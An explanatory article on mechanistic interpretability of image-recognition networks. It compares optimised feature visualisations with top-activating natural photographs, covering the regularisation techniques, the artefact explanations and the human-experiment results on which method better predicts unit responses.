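# Optimised feature visualisations and natural-image explanations of neural network units

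## Two ways to picture what a unit responds to

A neural network that recognises images contains thousands of small detectors, called units. Training determines what each unit responds to, but nobody labels the result. To find out, a researcher can have a computer construct a synthetic picture that makes a chosen unit respond strongly, called an optimised image or feature visualisation. Alternatively, the researcher can search a collection of photographs for the ones that make the unit respond strongly, called natural exemplars. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks process information internally. Researchers have used them side by side for about a decade and still disagree about how far to trust the synthetic pictures.

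### From pixels to activations

Most of this work concerns a single network. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and later writers usually call it InceptionV1. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and assigns it to one of 1,000 classes, such as "Siberian husky". The classes come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard 2012 version has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

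The network receives a picture as a list of 150,528 numbers, made up of a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The first layer applies 64 filters to it. Each filter is a small block of weights, 7 by 7 positions with one weight per colour at each, and the network slides it across the picture two pixels at a time. At each stop, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. One filter produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, which are high wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. That grid is called a channel, or sometimes a "feature map", and the numbers in it are activations.

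Later layers repeat the operation on the channels below them instead of on pixels. Leaving aside the size of the sliding step, the activation of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$ is

$$a_c(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_c+\sum_{k}\sum_{p,q} w_{c,k,p,q}\,h_k(i+p,\,j+q)\Big),$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th channel of the layer below, $w$ holds the filter's weights, $b_c$ is a constant, and $p$ and $q$ run over the positions inside the filter. The maximum with zero, known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, discards negative sums. Between some layers a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. In InceptionV1 the grids shrink and the channels multiply on the way up, from 64 channels of 112 by 112 after the first layer to 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 after the last of nine "Inception modules", blocks that run filters of several sizes in parallel. The researchers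 who study these modules label them mixed3a to mixed5b. A final step averages each of the 1,024 channels and combines the averages into 1,000 class scores.

The word "neuron" is slippery in this literature. Strictly it means one channel at one position, but many authors use it for the whole channel. The element that researchers usually want to explain is the channel, since the same filter produced every number in it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, follow the common practice of averaging the channel over its $H \times W$ positions, so that each image $x$ gets one number per unit:

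$$a_u(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}a_c(i,j).$$

By their count InceptionV1 has roughly seven thousand such units.

Units in different layers respond to different features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that units in an eight-layer network responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh patterns in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards, in layer 5. InceptionV1 has a similar progression. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes early units that respond to curves at particular angles, and a unit in mixed4c that responds to cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window with car windows at the top.

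Some of these features match no label in the training data. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found a channel in the fifth layer of another ImageNet network that responds to faces, although ImageNet has no face class. Presumably, detecting faces helps the network tell the labelled classes apart. Researchers want explanations of individual units because, as cases like this show, the list of classes is a poor guide to what a network detects.

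Units in the first layer need no special method. Their weights apply directly to red, green and blue values, so a 7-by-7 filter can be displayed as a tiny colour picture. This picture also shows what the unit responds to most strongly, because the response at one position before the ReLU is a weighted sum, and among all patches of equal overall strength, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest sum. Units in higher layers need an indirect method. A second-layer filter has 64 weights at each position, one for every channel below, so they cannot be displayed as a colour. The ReLU and pooling also allow many quite different patches to produce the same activation. For this reason, inspection of filters had mostly stopped at the first layer, as Zeiler and Fergus noted, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the very first layers out of their study.

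### Constructing an image

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009 to treat the matter as an optimisation problem. Fix the network's weights, pick a unit $u$, and look for the image

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big(a_u(x)-R(x)\big).$$

The first term is the unit's activation. The second, $R(x)$, is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural picture. Without a regulariser, the search tends to produce patterned noise that activates the unit strongly but that people cannot interpret.

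No formula gives $x^*$ directly, so the computer climbs towards it. It starts from random noise and calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to the image: 150,528 numbers, each of them the rate at which the activation would rise if one pixel value rose slightly. It then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus, but there the images stay fixed and the weights change. Yosinski and colleagues write one step as

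$$x\leftarrow r\Big(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial x}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $r$ is an operation, such as a slight blur, that nudges the image back towards something natural. The general name for the procedure is activation maximisation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, whose version became the standard one, ran 2,560 steps per image.

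Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the image that activates the unit most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the problem is in general non-convex, meaning that there are many separate maxima, and gradient ascent finds a local one. Different starting noise can therefore lead to a different picture. Yosinski and colleagues consider this useful because the variation among the pictures gives some idea of which changes the unit tolerates.

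The target need not be a channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert list several, and the choice alters the picture:

- one neuron, meaning a channel at a single position
- a whole channel, which they used for most of their images
- an entire layer, by maximising the sum of its squared activations (the "DeepDream" objective)
- a class score, the network's raw evidence for a label
- a class probability, which the network computes from all the scores together

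The channel objective averages the score over the grid, so an image can raise it by repeating the preferred pattern in every corner. A picture full of eyes therefore need not mean that the unit responds to many eyes at once. The last two targets, the raw score of a class and its probability, can also favour different images. The probability of class $k$ is $e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, where the $s_j$ are the scores, so an optimiser can raise it by lowering every other score while adding little of class $k$ to the picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images from the raw scores. They give the lowering of other scores as the usual explanation, but allow that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise.

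### Searching a dataset

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe a typical procedure for choosing natural exemplars in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They resized each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to the central 224 by 224, and ran it through InceptionV1. For each channel they studied, they averaged the grid of activations into one number, sorted the images by that number, and took their examples from both ends of the list.

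The images with the lowest activations are informative because Borowski and colleagues recorded activations before the ReLU, where they can be negative. These images therefore lower the unit's sum the most, rather than just leaving it at zero. Optimisation can also minimise a unit's activation, and the study's synthetic images included both maximising and minimising sets.

One choice in this procedure is how many images to show. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the top nine for each channel, rather than only the top one, so that viewers could see what varied among them. Even nine may be too few. The top nine training images for a face channel studied by Yosinski and colleagues all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat and to lions.

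The other choice is whether to show the whole photograph or only the part the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus found a layer-5 channel whose top nine image patches appeared to have little in common. They ran the activation backwards through the network to the pixels to mark the structure that caused it, and found that the channel was responding to grass in the background rather than the objects in front. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a related difficulty in vision transformers, a newer type of network that handles an image as a grid of patches. Many early-layer features there fire in only a few patches, sometimes in one, so the full image doesn't help explain them. The paper shows the strongest patches instead.

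Ranking images by activation remains the default. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes it as the existing approach even in automated work, where a language model receives the top-ranked images and writes a description of the feature.

Searching for natural images requires a dataset and can find only what that dataset contains. Activation maximisation needs only the network and, in practice, a regulariser, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints of this kind may introduce biases. The same paper says that activation maximisation takes less computation, though that probably depends on how many units one wants to explain. A single pass over the dataset ranks images for every unit in the network, whereas each optimised image is a separate job. Zimmermann and colleagues needed between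 two and ninety minutes on one graphics card for each batch of optimised images.

### One unit seen both ways

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show unit 143 of mixed4a both ways, which makes it a good case for comparison. The unit is a channel in the third of the nine Inception modules, and it produces a 14-by-14 grid of activations for any input image.

Plain optimisation turns the starting noise into a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges. From this picture alone, one might conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images together, with an added term that rewards them for differing from one another, produced some pictures without eyes and one with upward-curving edges. The pictures still shared the texture of fur, so that texture must be closer to what drives the unit.

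The photographs that strongly activated the unit were broadly consistent with the second reading. One showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to those of dog fur to activate the unit.

The spoon photograph is more informative than another dog photograph would have been. Dog photographs fit "dog", "dog's head" and "fur" equally well, and ImageNet has many of them, covering about a hundred breeds. The spoon has a fur-like texture but no other feature of a dog, so it is evidence against "dog" and "dog's head". Finding it was lucky, though, and a dataset without it would have left the question open. The optimised images led to the same answer without that luck, although the first one suggested a wrong answer. This is also a single, chosen example, and nobody in this exercise tested whether a person who has learned "fur texture" can predict which of two new photographs the unit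 will respond to more.

Olah and colleagues conclude from cases like this one that the two kinds of image are useful for different things. They argue that an optimised image shows something that causes the unit to activate, because everything in it is there to raise the activation. Photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something unrelated.

Others doubted the optimised images from early on. Zeiler and Fergus objected in 2013 that the method needed careful initialisation and gave no information about the variations a unit tolerates. Borowski and colleagues list later concerns that the attractive images depend heavily on human-designed regularisers, that researchers publish the best ones, and that a network may rely on patterns people cannot perceive. Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers tuned the method mainly on InceptionV1, and they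 found that the same settings did not work well on other networks.

Even in InceptionV1, the deeper layers have been hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that he and his colleagues at first found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. He once shared the view that this was because networks pack unrelated features into the same units, but he now attributes it to weak tools and flaws in the network's architecture.

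The dispute over optimised images covers three questions: whether a person can read the picture, whether it helps them predict the unit's response to a new image, and whether it accurately reflects how the network processes ordinary photographs. An answer to one does not settle the other two, because a picture can be legible and still be a poor guide to what the unit responds to.

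## The case for optimised images

A photograph that strongly activates a unit also contains much that has nothing to do with the unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) met this problem in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* when trying to describe units beyond the first layer. They considered collecting the dataset images with the highest activations, but they would have had to decide how many to keep and work out what the images had in common. They also could not easily see which part of each image had produced the response. They realised that they did not need to restrict the search to existing images, and this led to activation maximisation. Later arguments for optimised images are based on much the same problem with photographs.

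### Causes and correlates

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely correlates with the cause. For example, most photographs that activate a unit that responds to wheels also show car bodies and roads, so a person who sees only the photographs cannot tell which of the three matters. Optimisation can start from noise, which contains none of them. Each step follows the gradient to raise the unit's activation, so it does not push the image towards a road if roads have no effect on the unit. The finished image should therefore show wheels and little else.

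The same group relied on this argument in later work. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, and they describe only the optimised image as establishing a causal link. *Curve Detectors*, a longer study of those units, makes the same point by saying that running a detector in reverse produces a curve.

A network can respond to features that a person would not consider essential. In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Anyone looking through those photographs would have seen the arms too, but would not have known that the network used them as evidence for the label.

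Optimised images can also reveal a response that the top photographs don't show. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responds most strongly to dog faces and also responds to flowers. The nine training images that activate it most strongly contain no flowers, but its optimised images partly show them.

One weakness of the causal argument is that parts of an optimised image may have contributed almost nothing to the activation, and a viewer cannot tell which. Yosinski and colleagues noticed this problem while designing their regularisers. Even when part of the picture already shows the main thing a unit responds to, the gradient for the remaining pixels is rarely exactly zero, so they drift towards some pattern that raises the activation very slightly. The causal argument also does not establish that the picture helps people identify causes in real photographs. The Brendel Group's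 *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* describes an experiment in which people who had seen optimised images were right 67% of the time when judging which of two partly covered photographs activated a unit more.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also claim that optimisation is more flexible. A researcher can add a second unit's activation to the objective to see how an image that activates one unit would have to change to activate both. Repeating the optimisation at different stages of training shows how a feature develops. A fixed collection of photographs is of limited use for either purpose because it may not contain the images needed.

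This flexibility matters most for combinations of units. If each unit in a layer is one axis of a space, then any combination of units is a direction in that space, and activation maximisation works for a direction $v$ as well as for a single unit:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\Big(\sum_u v_u\,a_u(x)-R(x)\Big).$$

When Olah and his co-authors added a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, the optimised image was a black-and-white mosaic. They could also move gradually from one unit to another by changing the weights in the sum, though they added a term that kept lower-layer activations similar so that the intermediate images would look better.

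Random directions often looked interpretable to them, but less often than single units did. They acknowledged that they had hand-picked the random directions they published and had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions. Blending two units also reveals little about a layer in which hundreds are active together.

### From small patches to ImageNet

The first version of the method worked on very small images. Erhan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers, without labels, on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images measuring 12 by 12. They looked for

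$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a_u(x),$$

where $\|x\|$ is the overall strength of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and $\rho$ is the average strength of the images in the dataset. Without a limit of this kind, the optimiser could keep raising the activation of a first-layer unit just by turning up the contrast. After every gradient step they rescaled the image to strength $\rho$.

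The results were better than the researchers had expected. They started each optimisation from nine different random images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even though the optimisation problem can have many local maxima. They also fed each unit's optimised pattern to the other units in the network and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they came from. In the third layer, some units' patterns resembled digits when the network was trained on digits, and some showed corners when it was trained on patches of natural images.

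When Erhan and colleagues moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, optimisations from different starting points no longer agreed. They suspected that the method had worked on smaller images because those images varied so little, and they doubted that a unit in a higher layer would have any simple picture once images became large. They hoped that convolutional networks, which apply the same filter everywhere, would help. A modern ImageNet input has about 125 times as many pixels as their 20 by 20 patches.

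In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the method to networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and believed they were the first to do so. They replaced the fixed strength with a penalty, maximising $S_c(x)-\lambda\|x\|^2$, where $S_c(x)$ is image $x$'s score for class $c$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. They started from an all-zero image and added the average training image to the result. Their pictures show several aspects of a class at once, scattered over the frame. Yosinski and colleagues later called such images "slightly discernible".

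By 2015 there were good reasons to think that optimised images could not get much better. Researchers had shown that optimisation tends to produce extreme pixel values, structured fine patterns and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement, which Yosinski and colleagues call "hacks". A common explanation was that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell classes apart. It might recognise a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs, in which case no optimiser could recover the legs.

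Yosinski and colleagues suggested instead that the constraints on the image had been too weak. They combined four operations:

- shrinking every pixel value slightly at each step
- blurring the image every few steps
- setting pixels with small values to zero
- setting pixels that contribute little to the activation to zero

They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. Some of the resulting pictures had coherent large-scale structure, such as beetles more than 100 pixels across. This suggested that the network had learned more about whole objects than the jaguar explanation allowed.

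### Where the noise comes from

Much of the work after 2009 went into suppressing the fine, noisy patterns that appear without a regulariser. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that tuning the step size does not remove these patterns. If the optimisation runs long enough, the image also shows some of what the unit detects, but the patterns dominate. The researchers did not fully understand the cause, but they considered the network's architecture an important part of it.

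The architectural explanation is based on how gradients pass back through a convolution. The gradient for a pixel is a sum with one term for each filter position that covers the pixel. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, neighbouring pixels can have different numbers of terms. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) gives the example of a filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two. Pixels along a row alternate between one term and two, so in two dimensions some pixels have four times as many terms as others. InceptionV1's first filter is seven pixels wide and also moves in steps of two, which gives each pixel three or four terms along each axis and between 9 and 16 in two dimensions. Some pixels therefore tend to receive larger gradients than their neighbours whatever the picture shows, and the differences form a checkerboard. Further layers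 with large steps can add coarser checkerboards.

Odena and colleagues also found evidence in experiments where they trained image generators against a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones. In some cases, when the filters in the second network's first layer moved in steps of two pixels, the generated images developed a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With steps of one pixel, the pattern was very mild. Pooling probably causes less regular noise, because max-pooling passes the gradient back only to the position that held the largest value.

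Yosinski and colleagues proposed a different source for the fine detail: the statistics of natural images. In their networks, the five first-layer edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. For both groups to influence the next layer equally, the fine filters would need stronger connections. During backpropagation, these connections would multiply the gradient and favour fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues presented this as a tentative hypothesis, and it is compatible with the checkerboard explanation.

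The noise also has a close relation to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them. Suppose that every input value $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the activation. If $g_i$ is the gradient for that value, the activation rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|.$$

Changes to 150,528 input values can add up to a large effect even when each change is too small to notice. Unregularised activation maximisation follows the same gradient as an adversarial attack, but starts from noise instead of a photograph. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) adds support for this connection by noting that high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples. Odena and colleagues speculated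 that checkerboard gradients might make networks more vulnerable to such examples by concentrating influence on a few pixels, but they did not test this.

Some of the fine detail that looks like noise in optimised images may be a pattern that the network uses. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* cites earlier findings that networks can classify new images well using high-frequency features that people cannot recognise.

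### Three ways to suppress it

The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies, which are rapid changes from pixel to pixel. A total-variation penalty does this by making the optimiser minimise the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. An image is a sum of coarse and fine waves, and a blur weakens the fine ones most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that blurring is equivalent to penalising the squared strength of each wave, with a larger penalty at higher frequencies. But real edges also consist of high frequencies, so the penalty weakens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, is slightly better.

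The next remedy is to move the image around. Before each step, the procedure shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts, so that the optimiser in effect maximises an average over transformed copies:

$$\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[a_u(t(x))\big],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation. A pattern that raises the activation only when it lines up exactly with the filter's stops does badly on this average, while an eye or a wheel loses almost nothing when it shifts by a few pixels. Random shifts, usually called jitter, also move the checkerboard in the gradient relative to the picture, so that some of it cancels out over many steps. Odena and colleagues show this directly with DeepDream images: keeping the network at a fixed position gives severe artefacts, and changing the position at each step reduces them.

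These two remedies are not always enough. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) tried several remedies and got the best results by combining blurring with random scaling and shifts, but patterns from the strided convolutions remained. However, that study ran only 20 steps per image, compared with 2,560 in the standard method.

What Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert regard as their biggest technical contribution is to change the coordinates in which the optimiser works. Mordvintsev had found earlier that evening out the frequencies in the gradient changed the pictures dramatically, and they explained why. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels nearly always have similar values, so pixels are poor coordinates: changing one without its neighbours produces something unnatural. The strengths of the waves that make up a photograph are largely uncorrelated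 with one another, provided that the relation between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. The optimiser therefore adjusts a set of wave coefficients $z$, and the procedure builds the image from them:

$$x=M\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s\odot z).$$

Here $s$ multiplies each coefficient by the typical strength of that wave in natural images. The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into a picture, and $M$ mixes the colour channels. The colour step is necessary because red, green and blue values are also correlated in photographs. The researchers measured that correlation in the training set and removed it from the coordinates.

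The effect on noise follows from the chain rule. If $\hat g_f$ is the gradient for the wave of frequency $f$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $z_f$ changes the strength of that wave in the image by

$$\eta\, s_f^2\,\hat g_f.$$

In natural images, $s_f$ falls roughly as $1/f$, so for an equal gradient, a wave ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly. Adam, the update rule used, evens out step sizes between coordinates, which brings the difference closer to tenfold.

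Unlike a penalty, the change of coordinates leaves every maximum in place and alters only the optimiser's route, so the optimiser may arrive at a different maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether the change only speeds up optimisation or also acts as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they ran it for exponentially more steps, so it had not finished, which supports the first explanation. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce the fine patterns even with every other regulariser switched off, which supports the second. In the abstract of *Feature Visualization*, they lean towards the first, writing that the pictures are often limited by optimisation problems that standard techniques can solve.

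### More than one picture

A clean image can still mislead if it shows only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and his co-authors acknowledge that photographs have an advantage here, because a dataset offers varied examples at every level of activation, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme case. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) sought variety by starting the optimisation from different kinds of photograph, but Olah and his co-authors considered its success limited.

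The 2017 method instead uses a diversity term, the addition to the objective that gave the varied pictures of the fur unit. To measure how much the images in a set differ, Olah and his co-authors borrowed a tool from artistic style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the style of another. For each image, let $h_i(p,q)$ be the activation of channel $i$ at position $(p,q)$ of a chosen layer. The Gram matrix of the image has the entries

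$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p,q} h_i(p,q)\,h_j(p,q).$$

An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur. Two pictures with the same fur in different corners therefore count as alike. The diversity term compares every pair of images $a$ and $b$:

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot\operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\|},$$

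where $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a matrix out as one long list. Each fraction equals one when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. The optimiser maximises $C$ together with the unit's activation on every image.

Optimisation produced four different curved patterns for unit 97 of mixed4a and several kinds of ball for unit 9 of mixed5a. For another unit it produced images of cats, foxes and cars, which made Olah and his co-authors doubt that single units are always the right thing to explain.

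They noted that the term's pressure for images to differ can introduce unrelated content, such as eyes, or divide a feature unnaturally. For example, the ball pictures did not separate footballs from golf or tennis balls as clearly as a viewer might want. They wrote that methods that group real photographs split features more naturally but may be less helpful for working out what a network will do with different data. They had little understanding of which form of the term works best.

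If some pictures in a diverse set lack eyes, as with the fur unit, that is good evidence that the unit does not need them. An eye that appears in only one picture is much weaker evidence that the unit responds to eyes, because the diversity term might have put it there.

### The standard procedure

Put together, the 2017 method runs as follows:

1. Fix the network's weights, choose a unit, and draw small random wave coefficients $z$.
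2. Build the image from $z$ by scaling the waves, adding them up and mixing the colours.
3. Pad the image by 16 pixels and shift it by up to 16 pixels. Rescale it by a random factor from 0.95 to 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop the padding.
4. Run the result through the network and compute the unit's activation. For a set of several images, add the diversity term.
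5. Compute the gradient with respect to $z$ and take one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.05.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the total reaches 2,560 steps, then build the final image from $z$.

The procedure contains no photographs and takes little from them beyond the typical strengths of waves and the correlations between colours. This places it towards the weaker end of what Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call the spectrum of regularisation. The spectrum runs from optimisation without any constraint, through frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors, to a search through real photographs, which they treat as the strongest constraint.

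When an image is optimised without constraints, every feature in it is there because of the network, but the image looks nothing like those the network is given in use. Photographs are realistic, but they include objects that commonly appear together, such as a wheel and the road beneath it. Learned priors give the most photorealistic synthetic images, but they make it uncertain whether a given detail came from the network under study or from the prior.

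### Does the regulariser draw the picture?

Critics have applied that last worry to regularisers in general. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation". The unconstrained result means nothing to a human viewer, so researchers add assumptions about natural images until it does, and the viewer then interprets a picture that those assumptions have already shaped. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) argues similarly that once a method includes information about what makes images look appealing, it becomes hard to separate the effect of that information from the effect of the network. The same paper reprints some of the 2017 pictures of components in a late layer of GoogLeNet and finds no consistent concepts in them. It concludes that regularisation made the pictures attractive without making the components understandable.

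The history of the method gives the critics some support. Yosinski and colleagues chose their four regulariser settings after looking at the results of 300. For the class "gorilla", one of the four produces smooth, coarse shapes, another produces fine detail, and another shows only a sparse set of important regions. The network and the class are the same, so the differences in style must come from the regulariser. Yosinski and colleagues recommend looking at all four images together, which is sensible because anything that appears under different settings is more likely to come from the network.

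Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert accept the objection for learned priors but partly answer it for their own method. Some constraint is unavoidable, because optimising without one produces an adversarial example, which reveals little about how the network handles ordinary pictures. They therefore use weak constraints and check the predictions that the optimised images suggest against photographs.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that hand-designed regularisers match only the local statistics of natural images, such as smooth colour and correlated neighbouring pixels. The survey presents this as a shortcoming, because the resulting images lack realistic global structure. It is also a reason to think that such weak constraints cannot supply the content of a picture. A rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about beetles,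 so when a beetle appears in an optimised image, its shape must have come from the network.

For some units, evidence that involves no regulariser supports the same conclusion. Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors by drawing artificial curves at many angles and against different backgrounds. The units responded to curves near the expected angle and only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next angle began to respond. They also set a network's weights by hand to detect curves, and the result behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that the units also respond to some other, rare stimulus, and they note that several of these checks take far more effort for complex features such as dog heads.

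The objection is harder to answer when it concerns what regularisers remove. If a unit responds partly to fine patterns that people cannot recognise, a method that suppresses fine patterns will show only the recognisable part of its response. The picture would be accurate about that part, but a viewer could not tell from it that the rest was missing.

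## The case for natural images

Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most activate a unit requires no regulariser, such as a blur or a penalty, so there is no question of what a regulariser added or removed. Borowski and colleagues also argue that many regularisers exist to make optimised images look more natural, and if that is an improvement, natural images may be all that anyone needs.

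Photographs also better suit what a researcher usually wants to explain, which is what a unit does when the network processes ordinary pictures. Optimised images are far from ordinary. Borowski and colleagues found that they almost always activated a unit about ten times as strongly as its top photographs did. Part of the difference probably comes from the channel objective, which rewards repeating a pattern all over the image, whereas a photograph may contain it once. When the researchers tried to remove the difference by stopping each optimisation at the photographs' activation level, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Recognisable content seems to appear in an optimised image only after the activation has passed anything a photograph produces.

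Photographs can also show more of what a unit responds to, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert conceded in *Feature Visualization*. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to wheels and 70% as strongly to clock faces. An optimiser that maximises the unit's response will tend to leave out the clocks, but they will appear in a list of photographs ranked by the unit's response if someone reads far enough down it.

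These arguments are reasonable, but so is the opposing argument that photographs mix what causes a unit to respond with what merely appears alongside those causes. Borowski and colleagues believed they were the first to measure whether optimised visualisations or photographs better help people understand units inside a network, as opposed to its final decisions. They included photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to be more helpful.

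### The forced-choice task

In each trial, a participant sees nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activate one InceptionV1 unit, and nine on the left that activate it least. These reference images are either all optimised or all photographs. Two more photographs, the query images, appear in the centre. One activates the unit strongly, and the other produces one of the lowest activations in the dataset. The participant has to pick the strongly activating one, and guessing would be right half the time. The same click records their confidence on a scale from one to three. There is no time limit, and after each answer the screen shows which choice was correct.

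The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. The first author described the images on the right to lay participants as the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which of the two central images would be another favourite.

The researchers deliberately made the task easy because they wanted to know how much the pictures could help at best. When 50,000 photographs were ranked by how strongly they activated the unit, the strongly activating query was between 91st and 110th, and the other query was among the 20 lowest.

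Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. They judged 45 units. The researchers drew 36 of these at random, one from each of the four branches of each Inception module, and added nine that looked especially interpretable. Each participant judged every unit with optimised references, with photographs and with no references, and saw different query images each time. The optimised images came from the standard 2017 procedure with its published settings.

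The second experiment tested another 23 people (10 experts and 13 lay participants) on 80 units from five of the nine modules. It varied whether participants saw one reference image or nine, and whether they also saw the minimally activating images on the left. The figures below include a margin of two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
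|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine maximal and nine minimal | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second | Nine maximal and nine minimal | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second | One maximal | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The paper's abstract gives 65% instead of 64% for a single optimised image, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the conclusion.

### What the participants could predict

Optimised images clearly helped. Without any references, participants in the first experiment were close to chance, so the query photographs alone provided few clues. But reference photographs helped more, with an error rate of 8%, compared with 18% for optimised images. With reference photographs, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average and were much more often highly confident.

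Photographs did better than optimised images in all four conditions of the second experiment, but the size of their advantage is less certain. With the same number and kinds of reference images, photographs did about as well in both experiments, while optimised images did ten points worse in the second. The second experiment used a different sample of units, and the size of the advantage may depend a good deal on which units were sampled.

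Additional images also helped more when they were photographs. Going from one reference image to 18 raised accuracy by 18 points for photographs and by eight for optimised images. This fits the argument from variety, since a person who sees several photographs can disregard whatever they do not share, such as a lawn that appears in only one of them. The diversity term should give optimised images the same benefit, but in this experiment it was smaller.

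Lay participants did about as well as experts, with no significant difference between them, and both groups did better with photographs than with feature visualisations. Experts who had used feature visualisation themselves showed no consistent advantage over those who had only heard of it or did not know it, although some of these subgroups had only one person.

The experiment also bears on the suspicion that researchers publish only their best optimised images. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but was significant when the researchers analysed both kinds together (p = 0.035). They concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small. With ten participants and nine hand-picked units, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

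People's impressions of the optimised images varied widely. In a separate task, participants moved a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively a set of optimised images explained a set of photographs for the same unit. The average rating was close to neutral, although Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked all three units for interpretability. When participants in the second experiment rated the same units again at the end, only one of the three ratings had improved significantly. In interviews, a few participants called the optimised images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than longer thought.

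Results also varied widely between individual units. For one unit in mixed4d, only four of the ten participants were right with optimised images, but nine were right with photographs. For one in the last module, mixed5b, nine were right with optimised images and only four with photographs, contrary to the usual result. Ten answers are too few to say much about any single unit, but these two cases suggest that the two kinds of picture can fail on different units, so it is worth looking at both.

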